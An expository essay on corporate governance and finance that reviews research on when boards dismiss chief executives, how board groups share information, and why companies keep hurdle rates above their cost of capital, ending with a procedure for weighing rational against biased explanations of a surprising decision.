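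Investors reacted about equally to dismissals in good and bad times for the industry. When a company dismissed a chief executive who had been trailing the industry, its shares fell by an average of 1.6 percent over three days if industry returns were below the median, and by 1.9 percent if they were above it. This counts a little against the idea that boards make worse dismissal decisions in slumps, because investors might be expected to notice such mistakes, unless they too blame chief executives for the industry's performance.

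### Is the industry effect real?

The finding may also depend on how researchers decide who was fired, because companies rarely announce a dismissal. Researchers usually count a departure as forced if the press reports it that way, or if the chief executive was under 60 and left at short notice without a known reason. Journalists may be more likely to write that someone was "ousted" when results are bad, even if the whole industry did badly. If so, the data would show more forced departures in an industry slump even if boards ignored industry conditions completely.

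In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) re-examined the question using 60,816 company-years between 1991 and 2007. Chief executives left in 11.2 percent of company-years, excluding departures for reasons such as death, illness or a better job. Press articles described a forced departure in only about 1 percent of company-years. But among the larger companies whose records the researchers searched for severance payments, the company paid severance to a departing chief executive in 4.8 percent of company-years. Many departures that look voluntary are probably dismissals. Likewise, at least two of the four departures in the Israeli minutes could have passed for voluntary, although the board had pushed the chief executive out.

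Using all three measures, Fee and colleagues found that a company's performance relative to its industry strongly predicted departures. The industry's performance did so only under particular combinations of definitions and statistical methods, such as those using raw returns, which give a few extreme years a lot of influence. In the published version (2018), they call the evidence for an industry effect "both weak and fragile".

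The broadest measure includes many genuine retirements, which could hide an effect that exists only for dismissals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simple comparisons give similar results under the narrower measures. Boards clearly respond to relative performance, as the benchmark requires. It is still uncertain whether they also punish chief executives for a bad year in the industry, so an analyst should not treat the doubled risk as settled.

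### Just above zero

A rational board should treat a stock return of 0.1 percent almost exactly like one of −0.1 percent, since nobody can control a share price that precisely. In *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Raphael Flepp compared companies on either side of zero, using about 28,000 company-years. Chief executives with a barely positive return were 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs the next year than those with a barely negative one, a reduction of roughly half. Flepp found a similar difference in dismissals between companies that just beat the S&P 500 and those that just missed it.

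The oil company's need for a cost-cutter cannot explain this, because industry conditions are the same on both sides of zero. Labelling might explain part of it, if the people who classify departures are more likely to blame job performance after a loss. A board might also know that the sign means nothing but expect angry shareholders to care about it. In *Struck by Luck*, Flepp and Meier (2024) found that luck influenced boards less when they had experienced directors and more when misinformed institutional investors put pressure on them. Both misjudgement and pressure may therefore play a part.

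European football clubs provide evidence from outside the boardroom. Jedelhauser, Flepp and Meier used injuries to opposing players as a measure of luck. A manager deserves no credit for these injuries, but they affected whether he kept his job, especially when the club was already doing worse than expected.

### Comparisons with the wrong companies

Directors may also judge a chief executive against the companies they happen to know. A director might sit on the boards of a retailer, a software company and a hospital chain whose shares return −5, 30 and 12 percent in one year. The retailer's chief executive would look like the worst of the three, even if other retailers' shares lost 15 percent. American law bars people from serving on the boards of competing companies, so a director's other boards are usually a poor standard of comparison.

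Chen, Duchin and Fich (2025), in *Interlocked Benchmarking*, found this pattern at 2,590 American companies between 1997 and 2019. For each company, they calculated the share of independent directors who served on no worse-performing company's board. Among companies with below-median returns, boards dismissed 1.64 percent of chief executives a year in the third with the lowest share and 5.25 percent in the third with the highest. Some of that gap reflects worse results. After controlling for the company's own returns, its industry and many other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share still raised the probability of dismissal by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, against an average of 2.5 percent.

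When a director left the board for unrelated reasons, the results of that director's other companies stopped predicting dismissals, which suggests that boards weren't simply using those results as information about the economy. The 2008 financial crisis provided another test. Bank shares fell so far that, for any director who also sat on a bank's board, the bank became the worst performer among that director's companies. Non-financial companies with such directors became less likely to dismiss their chief executives. Biased press labels are unlikely to explain these findings, since few reporters check how a director's other companies are doing.

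These dismissals also turned out badly. At companies that were the worst performer for at least half of their independent directors, shares fell by 3.4 percent when the board announced a dismissal, compared with 1.0 percent where this was true of less than a quarter of them. Profitability then grew more slowly than at similar companies that had kept their chief executives. The effect was stronger for directors with more outside seats and for companies whose results were hard to predict, which suggests that directors use the comparison as a shortcut. This is better evidence of bias than the industry effect, because no one has offered a good reason for a board to compare its company with one in an unrelated industry.

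### Why do boards fire so few chief executives?

Boards may also dismiss too few people overall. In the earlier example, a replacement was worth $83 million after two bad years. If the board still keeps the chief executive, it is behaving as if a dismissal cost more than that. *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) applies the same reasoning with a much fuller model, in which boards learn about a chief executive's ability from profits. American boards at the time fired about 2 percent of chief executives a year. The model matches that rate only if boards act as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

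Taylor attributes most of the perceived cost of replacing a chief executive to entrenchment, meaning that the board protects the chief executive, and a smaller part to real costs such as severance. In Taylor's model, shareholder value would be 3 percent higher without the perceived cost. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, used a different model and put the cost of a replacement at 20 percent of the median company's annual earnings. He estimated that this cost lowers the company's value by 4.8 percent, mainly because companies end up with chief executives who don't suit them.

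The $200 million perceived cost of a dismissal is the value that makes the model fit the data, so it also reflects anything the model leaves out, such as dismissals recorded as voluntary departures. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen avoid relying on those records by estimating how many departures would not have happened if performance had been good. They put the share at 38 to 55 percent. Applied to the 11.2 percent of chief executives who left each year in Fee and colleagues' sample, that gives 4 to 6 percent a year, two or three times the rate Taylor was trying to explain. A higher true rate would imply a lower perceived cost. Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards seem to learn about ability slowly, which could look like entrenchment from outside.

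Boards' willingness to dismiss chief executives also changes quickly. According to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, a trade report from exechange, forced departures rose from 21.9 percent of chief executive exits in 2021 to 41.6 percent in 2024. The quality of chief executives can't have changed that much in three years. Some boards had probably put off replacing theirs during the pandemic.

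Directors have a selfish reason to delay firing a chief executive. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (Schmid, von Meyerinck and Romer, 2024) found that shareholders withhold more votes from directors after a forced departure, but only when it points to a failure by the board, such as poor monitoring. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports that withheld votes rise by nearly 20 percent on average and stay high for three years. Directors involved in such a departure are also more likely to leave the profession. A director who has let a weak chief executive stay too long may therefore prefer to wait for the executive to retire, even when the company would gain from acting at once.

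### Do groups choose better than individuals?

A board can judge more accurately than any one director, but only if its members don't all make the same errors. Suppose that each of nine directors has a 70 percent chance of judging a merger correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same forecast from the chief executive, and the forecast is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will also be right only 70 percent of the time.

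In experiments, groups generally reason better than individuals about what other people will do. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed the economic research and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher reached the same conclusion in a review that year. In a 2005 experiment, Kocher and Sutter had people play a game of guessing two-thirds of the average of all the guesses, alone or in teams of three. The teams began no closer to the rational answer, but they learned faster and earned more when they played against individuals.

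A choice closer to what game theory predicts can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one player has $10 and can send any of it to a second player. The experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Game theory predicts that a selfish first player will send nothing, so the first player keeps $10 and the second gets nothing. If the first player sends everything and gets half of the $30 back, both end up with $15. Kugler and colleagues found in 2007 that groups sent less than individuals in this kind of game. A board that negotiates like these groups may drive a hard bargain with a supplier and lose a profitable partnership.

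The groups in these experiments also had advantages that boards lack, since their members usually had the same payoff and the same information. Outside the laboratory, Larry Prather and Karen Middleton reported in 2002 that mutual funds run by teams did no better than funds run by one manager.

### What only one director knows

Groups do much worse when each member knows something different. Suppose three directors must choose whether to buy company X or company Y. All three know two points in favour of Y. Three equally important points favour X, but each director knows only one of them, and no two directors know the same one. Every director therefore counts two points for Y and one for X, and the board votes unanimously for Y. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have counted three points for X and two for Y.

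A discussion doesn't necessarily fix this, because more people can bring up a fact that everyone knows. If each director mentions any given fact with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ directors who know it will mention it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 0.5, each point for Y has an 87.5 percent chance of coming up and each point for X has a 50 percent chance. All three points for X come up only one time in eight.

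In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups often choose badly when information is divided among their members. Groups of four students read about three candidates for student president and chose one. When everyone had all the information, more than four-fifths of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information so that each member's share made this candidate look worse, fewer than a quarter did. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members knew everything.

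Directors usually get the same papers from management before a meeting. One director may also have learned something from a customer, a former colleague or another board, and this may be the only information that management did not select. Directors can ask questions between meetings and know one another's backgrounds, so they may be less likely to leave such information unshared than a group of students who have just met. Experiments find that groups share more information when their members disagree at the start. Boards that settle their differences before the meeting, as some directors prefer, could lose this benefit.

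### Groupthink and silent doubts

The best-known account of bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis described in 1972. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. His main example was the American government's decision to support the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

The evidence for the full groupthink theory is weak. Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, so he was likely to find fault with the discussions that ended in disaster. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded historical accounts of decisions by political leaders. They found that the symptoms of groupthink were associated with procedural faults, such as a leader pushing one view, but not with how close the group was. Laboratory experiments have also given little consistent support to the idea that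 closeness causes groupthink. A unanimous vote does not prove groupthink, since directors on the Israeli boards often argued before voting together.

In 2005, James Westphal and Michael Bednar proposed that directors keep quiet about their doubts because they underestimate how many colleagues share them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose seven of nine directors doubt the company's strategy, but each thinks only one other does. If none of them wants to speak without the support of at least three colleagues, nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence for agreement.

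Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors of poorly performing, medium-sized American companies, and compared each director's own concerns with what the others thought that director believed. Directors tended to underestimate how widely their colleagues shared their concerns. The more they underestimated this, the less often they raised the concerns and the less likely the company was to change its strategy. Friendships among the directors reduced the problem, presumably because friends tell each other what they think, whereas in the theory of groupthink, closeness is a danger.

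This survey is more direct evidence about boards than anything Janis had, because it measures what directors privately believed. But directors of a struggling company may exaggerate the doubts they had, and the researchers could not assign friendships or misperceptions at random. Still, the mechanism would explain how a board can support its chief executive for years and then withdraw that support within days, once a single director speaks up.

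### Self-interested or mistaken directors?

The agency view treats directors as rational people with interests of their own, such as keeping a well-paid seat. The behavioural view treats them as people who may want to serve the company but have little time, rely on shortcuts and misread one another. Hans van Ees, Jonas Gabrielsson and Morten Huse set out a behavioural theory of boards in 2009, drawing on Cyert and March's theory of the firm. The two views make different predictions:

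| | Agency view | Behavioural view |
|---|---|---|
| Which chief executives keep their jobs too long? | Those with power over the directors | Those whose luck has been good |
| Why does a director stay silent? | Criticism could cost the director the seat | The director thinks nobody else agrees |
| What would improve decisions? | Independent directors with shares in the company | Experience, more time and better comparisons |

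Chen and colleagues found that chief executives who also chaired the board were 1.6 to 2 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs, which fits the agency view. But Jenter and Kanaan found no consistent sign that powerful chief executives escaped blame for their industry's bad luck while still taking credit for its successes. They looked at founders and at chief executives with large shareholdings, unusually high pay or many insiders on their boards.

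The agency view better explains why dismissals are rare, and the behavioural view better explains some odd choices about whom to dismiss. Suppose two companies both trail their industries by 10 percentage points, but one returns 2 percent and the other −2 percent. If the chief executives are equally powerful, the agency view gives no reason to expect different treatment unless shareholders react to whether the return is positive or negative. The behavioural view predicts that the second chief executive is more likely to be dismissed, especially if the directors' other companies have had a good year.

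## High hurdle rates: a mistake or a strategy?

Most large companies decide whether to build a factory or open a shop by comparing the project's expected return with a hurdle rate, the minimum return they will accept. Many set this rate well above the level finance textbooks recommend and then keep it unchanged for years. Some economists think this is a mistake and others think it is sensible, though they largely agree on the facts.

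### The textbook rule

A company's cost of capital is the average return that its lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much of its value each group finances:

$$r = \omega(1-\tau)\,r_D + (1-\omega)\,r_E$$

Here $\omega$ is debt as a share of the company's market value, $r_D$ and $r_E$ are the returns that lenders and shareholders require, and $\tau$ is the tax rate, which matters because interest reduces taxable profit. Suppose debt makes up a fifth of a company's value, lenders require 6.25 percent, shareholders require 10 percent and the tax rate is 20 percent. Debt then contributes 1 percentage point to the cost of capital after tax and equity contributes 8, for a total of 9 percent.

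Suppose a company is considering a project, and its investors could earn 9 percent elsewhere at the same risk. The textbook hurdle rate for the project is then also 9 percent. The project costs 100 today and brings in 112 in a year, a return of 12 percent. Investors would have to put 112/1.09 = 102.75 into the 9 percent alternative to get the same amount, so the project is worth 2.75 more than it costs, but the company will reject it if its hurdle rate is 15 percent.

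A high hurdle rate lowers the value of long-lived projects more than that of short-lived ones. An income of 10 a year forever is worth 111 at 9 percent but 67 at 15 percent, so a company that would pay 90 for it at the lower rate would refuse at the higher one.

### What companies tell investors

Managers of listed companies sometimes mention their hurdle rate on regular conference calls with analysts. In early 2014 the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent. For *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021 and found 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 companies. The hurdle rates averaged 15.7 percent, while companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4 percent.

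Much of this difference comes from accounting. Many companies leave some overhead out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. Suppose a new shop costs 100 and earns 15 a year, but also adds 4 a year to head-office costs. Its return is 15 percent before those costs and 11 percent after them, so a 15 percent hurdle that ignores them is no stricter than an 11 percent hurdle that includes them. Gormsen and Huber could be sure that a company had counted all its overhead in only 15 percent of cases, and the average hurdle rate in those cases was 11.5 percent.

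Surveys give a figure in between. *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* (Barry, Carlin and colleagues, 2024) uses six surveys of finance chiefs from 2011 to 2022, which included many small and private firms.

| Source | Average hurdle rate | Average cost of capital | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference calls, all hurdle rates | 15.7% | 8.4% | 7.3 |
| Conference calls, all overhead counted | 11.5% | 8.4% | 3.1 |
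| Surveys, all firms | 13.9% | 8.8% | 5.1 |
| Surveys, firms with a hurdle above their cost of capital | 14.7% | 8.2% | 6.6 |

Even the 3.1 figure is approximate, because the 8.4 percent comes from a different and larger set of companies. Wood (2026), in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered*, obtained further figures from Huber. In these, the median gap among companies that count all their overhead is 2 points, and at least a tenth of those companies have no gap. So if high hurdle rates are a mistake, it is a smaller one than it appears from the 15.7 percent figure.

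### Companies rarely change their hurdle rates

Gormsen and Huber found that a company's hurdle rate had changed in only 17 percent of cases when they compared two observations within two years of each other, and in about three-quarters when the observations were at least 12 years apart. About 70 percent of companies revised their estimate of their cost of capital within two years, so managers weren't simply unaware that capital had become cheaper. In 2015 the finance chief of Ball Corporation said that the company's hurdle rate was still 9 percent, although its cost of capital had fallen below 6 percent.

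When the cost of capital changes by one point, the hurdle rate changes on average by almost nothing over two years, about 0.25 points over three to four years, and about 0.6 points over 12 years or more. This evidence supports slow adjustment, but the last estimate is too imprecise to show whether adjustment is ever complete. In their research summary *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) describe the adjustment beyond five years as close to one-to-one, but their chart shows the same 0.6 for the longest periods.

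Capital became cheaper over this period, so the gap grew. In the United States, the gap after allowing for overhead rose from about 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. Gormsen and Huber estimate that slow adjustment accounts for more than half of the increase.

Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, found the same stability in surveys of finance chiefs. Hurdle rates had barely moved in 35 years, although market interest rates had fallen considerably. Of the American companies he surveyed, 41 percent said they had not changed their hurdle rate by a point or more in the past decade.

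Hurdle rates also seem to affect how much companies invest. When a company raised its hurdle rate by one percentage point, its net investment over the next year was lower by about 0.8 percent of the value of its plant and equipment. Gormsen and Huber calculate that the growing gap is large enough to explain most of the shortfall in American companies' investment since 2002, which has been much lower than economists would expect from the companies' high share prices. These findings do not prove that higher hurdle rates caused the lower investment, because a company short of money might raise its hurdle rate in order to invest less.

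### Habit, caution and optimistic forecasts

The main explanations for high hurdle rates have different implications:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Inertia or a simple rule | The gap grows when capital gets cheaper and shrinks when it gets dearer |
| Correction for optimistic forecasts | Projects that barely pass earn about the cost of capital in the end |
| Too little money or too few managers | Hurdle rates fall when the shortage eases |
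| The value of waiting | Hurdle rates are higher for risky projects that are hard to reverse |
| Market power | Companies with weak competitors keep the largest gaps |
| Bargaining | The gap is larger where a company negotiates from a weak position |

Inertia fits the years after 2002 well. A company that set a 12 percent hurdle when its capital cost 10 percent, and left it there while the cost fell to 7, has widened the gap from 2 points to 5 without making a decision. Graham suggests that managers are satisficing by keeping a rule that has worked well enough. But inertia can't explain why the gap existed in the first place. Gormsen and Huber compared their data with a 1990 survey and estimate that the gap had already grown by 2.3 points between 1990 and 2003, mostly because hurdle rates rose. The comparison is rough because the companies were not the same.

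Managers usually defend a high or stable hurdle rate as discipline. In the calls where they gave a reason, 59 percent of companies argued that it creates value for shareholders, and 33 percent mentioned risk. The first argument is wrong if it means that rejecting a project that returns 12 percent makes shareholders richer when capital costs 9 percent. It makes more sense if the hurdle rate is a response to an agency problem. Executives who want to run a larger company will find it harder to push through a favourite project if they can't adjust the rate to suit it.

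A high hurdle rate could also correct for optimism. If managers overstate every return by 6 points, a 15 percent hurdle works like a 9 percent one. This correction is crude because it rejects an honest manager's 12 percent project and accepts an exaggerator's 9.5 percent project, which he presents as 15.5. Barry and colleagues found that companies' average returns were typically several points above their cost of capital, and concluded that high hurdle rates do more than offset optimism. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company's best projects could raise its average even if those that barely passed earned only 9 percent.

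Graham proposes a different link to forecasting. Finance chiefs forecast too narrow a range of outcomes, so it may help to choose projects with a large expected profit, which can disappoint and still be worthwhile. But the forecasts miss good surprises as well as bad ones, so a risk-neutral company wouldn't normally need this cushion. Its managers might need it, because a bad surprise tends to hurt their careers more than a good one helps.

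Uncertainty about the cost of capital justifies a slightly higher hurdle rate. Suppose the true cost is 9 percent, but a finance chief is equally likely to estimate 7 or 11. An income of 10 a year forever is worth 111, but the finance chief will value it at either 143 or 91, for an average of 117. Bessembinder and Décaire pointed out this upward error in 2021. Adding about 0.4 percentage points to each estimate would remove the error in this example, but the usual gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital is much larger.

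### Too little money, too few managers, or a reason to wait

If capital costs 9 percent, projects returning 12, 14 and 18 percent are all worth doing, but a company whose only engineering team can handle one of them should choose the last. In surveys, about 60 percent of finance chiefs who set the hurdle above the cost of capital said they did so to prioritise projects. They mentioned shortages of money and staff less often in 2019, when the economy was strong, than in 2011 or 2022. A company could hire another team, though that can take a year or two. A shortage of managers is therefore a poor explanation for a gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital that lasts for decades, unless good managers are scarce everywhere.

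Wood thinks that the lasting shortage is of money. In his model, a company can sustain growth at rate $g$ only if its profit margin $\pi$ is large enough:

$$\pi \ge \frac{1+f-x}{e}\,k\,g$$

Here $k$ is the investment needed for each extra unit of annual sales, $x$ is the share of that investment that outsiders will finance, $f$ is the amount the company adds to its cash reserves for each unit invested, and $e$ is the share of profit it can keep after interest, tax and payments to shareholders. Suppose $k$ is 1.5, $x$ is 0.4, $f$ is 0.1 and $e$ is 0.5. To grow by 10 percent a year, the company needs a profit margin of 21 percent. If its margin is 14 percent, it can grow by only 6.7 percent, so it has to turn down some profitable projects. It should rank its projects by return and accept the best until the money runs out. If the last project it can afford returns 15 percent, the right hurdle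 rate is 15 percent.

This would also explain the slow adjustment. When interest rates fall, a company with long-term debt goes on paying the old rates until it refinances, which can take ten years or more, so it has little extra money to invest at first. But Wood could not test the theory on the conference-call data, which other researchers can't use for legal reasons. Among the finance chiefs quoted, he found only one, at the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, who gave this explanation. He suspects that others keep quiet because talk of limited finance would alarm investors, which would make the theory harder to test against what managers say. The theory has particular trouble explaining companies that spend heavily on buying back their own shares, because they could have invested the money. Wood answers that shareholders insist on some payments.

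Waiting can be valuable even for a company with plenty of money. Suppose a company has a 9% cost of capital and is considering a plant that costs 100 whether it builds now or next year and cannot be resold. Next year the plant will be worth either 140 or 84, with equal probability. Building now is worth 112/1.09 − 100 = 2.75. If the company waits, it can build only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × 40/1.09 = 18.3. It should wait, even though the plant's expected return of 12% is above the cost of capital. A high hurdle rate is a rough way to reach the same decision. Gormsen and Huber found that when risk increased, hurdle rates rose more at companies whose assets were hard to resell, as this explanation implies. The explanation works less well for a project that a competitor will take if the company waits.

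### Can companies with market power afford the mistake?

Gormsen and Huber think that market power helps companies survive a costly hurdle rate. Companies with little market power lowered their hurdle rates after 2002 as capital became cheaper, while those with more kept theirs steady. If a company's market power was one standard deviation above average at the start, its hurdle rate rose by about 1.8 percentage points over the period relative to an average company's.

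This pattern resembles that of the car dealers, who made more errors where they had fewer rivals. But the researchers inferred market power from profit margins, and Wood objects that a company may have high margins because it is unusually productive. Such a company also has more good projects than it can finance, so his theory predicts a large gap too. Market power, risk and financing limits together explain less than a tenth of how much the gap varies across companies.

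### A high hurdle rate as a bargaining position

In all these explanations, a project has a fixed cost and return before anyone compares it with the hurdle rate. Barry and colleagues start from the fact that companies negotiate many of their costs. A manager who wants to build a factory has to agree a price with a landowner. If head office won't approve anything below 15 percent, the manager can truthfully say that the factory will go ahead only if the land is cheaper. "The hurdle rate becomes a line in the sand," John Barry told Rice Business, in *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?*

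The model has two sides, the company and the landowner. Each puts in an amount $x$ and requires $H$ back for each unit, so a 15 percent hurdle means that $H$ is 1.15. The company's share of the gains from a deal is

$$\theta = \frac{x_F H_F}{x_F H_F + x_O H_O}$$

where $F$ stands for the company and $O$ for the landowner. Suppose both put in 100 and have a true cost of capital of 9 percent. If both use 9 percent as their hurdle, each gets half. If the company tells its negotiators that the hurdle is 15 percent, its share rises to 115/224, or 51.3 percent. In return, it loses every project worth between 218 and 224, because such a project can no longer satisfy both sides.

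In the simplest version, the company's benefit is its share multiplied by the range of project values that still lead to a deal. If projects are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 460, the benefit is 0.5 × 242 = 121 with a 9 percent hurdle and 0.513 × 236 = 121.2 with a 15 percent one. The best hurdle rate is 14.9 percent. This calculation probably exaggerates how much the company loses from a high hurdle, because it gives a barely worthwhile project as much weight as an excellent one.

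The gain is also tiny in the researchers' own calibration. A gap of 5.1 points raises the company's value by 0.11 percent, whereas the lost projects alone would reduce it by 4.4 percent. The model is therefore better at explaining why a high hurdle rate does little harm, and so persists, than why a company would adopt one.

The strategy can also explain why hurdle rates change so little. In the example, if the cost of capital falls from 9 to 5 percent for both sides, the best hurdle rate drops only from 14.9 to 14.8 percent. But the strategy works less well if everyone uses it. If the landowner also adopts a 15 percent hurdle, each side's benefit falls to 115, about 5 percent less than if both had stayed at 9 percent.

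The survey evidence is mixed:

- **Cost of capital:** when it is one point higher, the gap is about 0.3 points smaller, as the model predicts. Inertia predicts this too, because the gap shrinks whenever the cost of capital rises and the hurdle rate doesn't keep up.
- **Dependence on a few customers:** this weakens a company's bargaining position. The gap was about 0.3 points larger for each standard deviation of extra dependence, although such companies were no more likely to have a gap at all.
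- **Physical assets:** manufacturing, construction, mining and energy companies had larger gaps, perhaps because they bargain over land and equipment. Their investments are also hard to reverse, so the value of waiting could explain this equally well.
- **Profit margins:** among companies that sell to other businesses, those in industries with higher margins had smaller gaps. Gormsen and Huber found the opposite in the conference calls, using a similar measure of margins.

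The last result is the strongest evidence against the theory, because high margins should mean a strong bargaining position and little need for a high hurdle rate. The two samples include different kinds of companies, but nobody has shown that this difference explains the conflicting results.

Barry and colleagues also compared companies' actual returns with their hurdle rates. About 9 percent of the returns were up to half a point above the hurdle, and only 3.5 percent were up to half a point below it. There was no such jump at the cost of capital. Managers evidently care about reaching the hurdle rate. They may reach it by bargaining harder, but they could also delay some spending or adjust the accounts.

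In Chen and Jiang's model (*Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information*, 2004), a high hurdle rate also gives managers a reason to find out more about their projects, though the firm again loses some good ones.

### One rate for every division

Most companies also use a single hurdle rate for every project. This practice is harder to explain as rational, because the textbook rate depends on the project's risk. Suppose a company owns a water utility, whose projects should return at least 6 percent, and a software business, whose riskier projects should return at least 12 percent. If it applies 9 percent to both, it will cost its shareholders money by rejecting a water project that returns 8 percent and accepting a software project that returns 10 percent.

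Philipp Krüger, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar showed in 2015 that companies that use a single rate for all projects invest too much in relatively risky projects and too little in safe ones. They found a similar pattern in takeovers. A company in a safe industry that applies its own low rate to a riskier target will overvalue it. Investors reacted worse to takeovers in which the target was riskier than the buyer.

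A shortage of money or managers could justify a high hurdle for both divisions, but not favouring the software project over the water project. Bargaining also can't explain why a company would overpay for a risky target, since a buyer who wants a low price should use a high rate.

The best defence of a single rate is that, with separate rates, head office would have to estimate the risk of each division, and every division's managers would argue that their own risk was low. If the divisions are similar, a single rate does little harm. The defence is weaker for a company with very different businesses, especially in a large takeover, when it has the resources to work out a separate rate. Companies can also use different rates when they want to. Gormsen and Huber report that some of the largest energy companies have applied lower rates to their greener divisions since 2016.

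### Several explanations can be true at once

A company might have set its hurdle rate at 15 percent because its forecasts left out 4 points of overhead and it had too few engineers to take on every good project. Later it hires more engineers and its cost of capital falls, but nobody revises the rate. The high hurdle helps its negotiators get slightly better prices, so profits hold up and the board sees no reason to reconsider. The rate was a sensible choice at first, but the company now keeps it out of habit.

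Inertia is the best-supported explanation for the growing gap. Overhead explains much of the gap's apparent size, while risk and the value of waiting explain some of the differences between companies. Optimistic forecasts and bargaining may contribute, but other explanations fit the same evidence about as well.

Shareholder pressure to lower hurdle rates would lead to more worthwhile investment if Gormsen and Huber are right that many large gaps are mistakes, but if Wood is right, it would push companies to start more projects than they can pay for.

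## How to choose between explanations of a surprising decision

A single surprising decision can be as hard to explain as a high hurdle rate, because an outsider can nearly always think of both an aim that would make the decision rational and a bias that would make it an error.

Suppose a board sells its packaging division, which earns 12 a year, for 90. If those earnings would continue forever and the cost of capital is 10 percent, the division is worth 120, so the board seems to have sold it for 30 too little. Perhaps the directors knew that the division's largest customer was about to leave, which would cut its profit to 8 a year and its value to 80. Perhaps they needed cash quickly to buy another company. Or perhaps they valued the division at a hurdle rate of 15 percent, which also gives 80, and wrongly thought 90 was a good price.

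### Why both kinds of explanation come too easily

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a computer could learn what people want by watching what they do. They described a person as a set of aims and a "planner", the process that turns those aims into actions. Any behaviour can be matched with any aims by choosing a suitable planner. The sale fits equally well with a board that wants money and chose badly, one that wants to lose money and chose well, or one that has no aims and sells whatever anyone asks for.

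More observations don't solve the problem, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either, because reversing both the aims and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. This part of the argument is less formal, since an explanation's simplicity depends partly on the language it is written in. Observers therefore have to bring in an assumption from outside, for example that directors would rather see the company gain money than lose it. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it is much harder to say how much money directors would give up for safety, prestige or a quiet life.

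An analyst can also make a decision look rational by attributing the right beliefs to whoever made it. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) describes a game in which players choose between a safe gamble that pays 7 or 1 and a risky one that pays 20 or 0. Players have an even chance of the higher payoff if they choose the same gamble as the others; otherwise they get the lower one. Each player can expect 10 if everyone takes the risky gamble, but only 4 if everyone plays safe. Someone who thinks the others will play safe should still do the same, because the risky gamble would then pay nothing. Erev and colleagues note that almost any behaviour in this game is rational under some assumption about the players' beliefs. Similarly, a company's decision to follow its rivals into a bad market is rational under some assumption about its directors'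 beliefs.

Explanations based on bias can be just as flexible. In *Surrogates for Theory*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer complains that psychologists often offer a label in place of a theory. After several reds in a row at roulette, many people expect black, but after a basketball player scores several times in a row, many expect another score. Psychologists have attributed both of these opposite beliefs to "representativeness". Loss aversion can likewise explain opposite decisions by a board. It can account for selling a struggling division early, out of fear of further losses, or late, out of reluctance to accept the loss already made. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) objects more broadly that behavioural economics has ended up portraying psychology as the study of irrationality.

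To be worth anything, an explanation has to predict something besides the decision that prompted it:

| Explanation of the sale | What else one would expect |
|---|---|
| The directors knew that a customer was leaving | Profit falls soon after the sale, and the board would have refused an offer of 75 |
| The company needed cash for a purchase | It spends the money soon, and had already tried to borrow or cut its dividend |
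| The directors used too high a discount rate | They also turn down investments that return 12 percent, and may reconsider if someone shows them the calculation |

The evidence must also fit one explanation better than the others. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, gives an example from 1940. Britain and Norway had detected German ships moving towards Norway, but expected them to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course seemed to confirm this, although an invasion fleet heading for Norway would have taken the same course. Similarly, a hurried sale is consistent with both a board that needed cash and a careless one.

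### A procedure

It helps to collect the evidence in a fixed order, before settling on an explanation:

1. Find out who decided. It may have been the whole board, a committee, or a chief executive whose plan the board merely approved.
2. Establish what those people wanted, using evidence from before the decision, such as the company's charter, pay contracts and earlier choices.
3. Work out what they knew at the time, leaving out anything that emerged later.
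4. List the options they had. A sale at 90 looks much better if a bank was about to demand repayment of a loan.
5. Calculate the benchmark for those aims, that information and those options, using a range of plausible figures. If the cost of capital is 13 percent instead of 10, the division is worth 92 and there is hardly anything to explain.
6. If a gap remains, look at how the board reached the decision, what it did in comparable cases, and how it responds to incentives and to correction.

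Knowing who made a decision can help explain how they saw the problem. Jervis cites an experiment in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from departments such as sales, accounting and production the same information about a company. The researchers asked what would be best for the company as a whole, but the answers strongly reflected each executive's own department. If three former finance chiefs dominate a board, their view of the packaging division may differ from that of someone who has run a factory.

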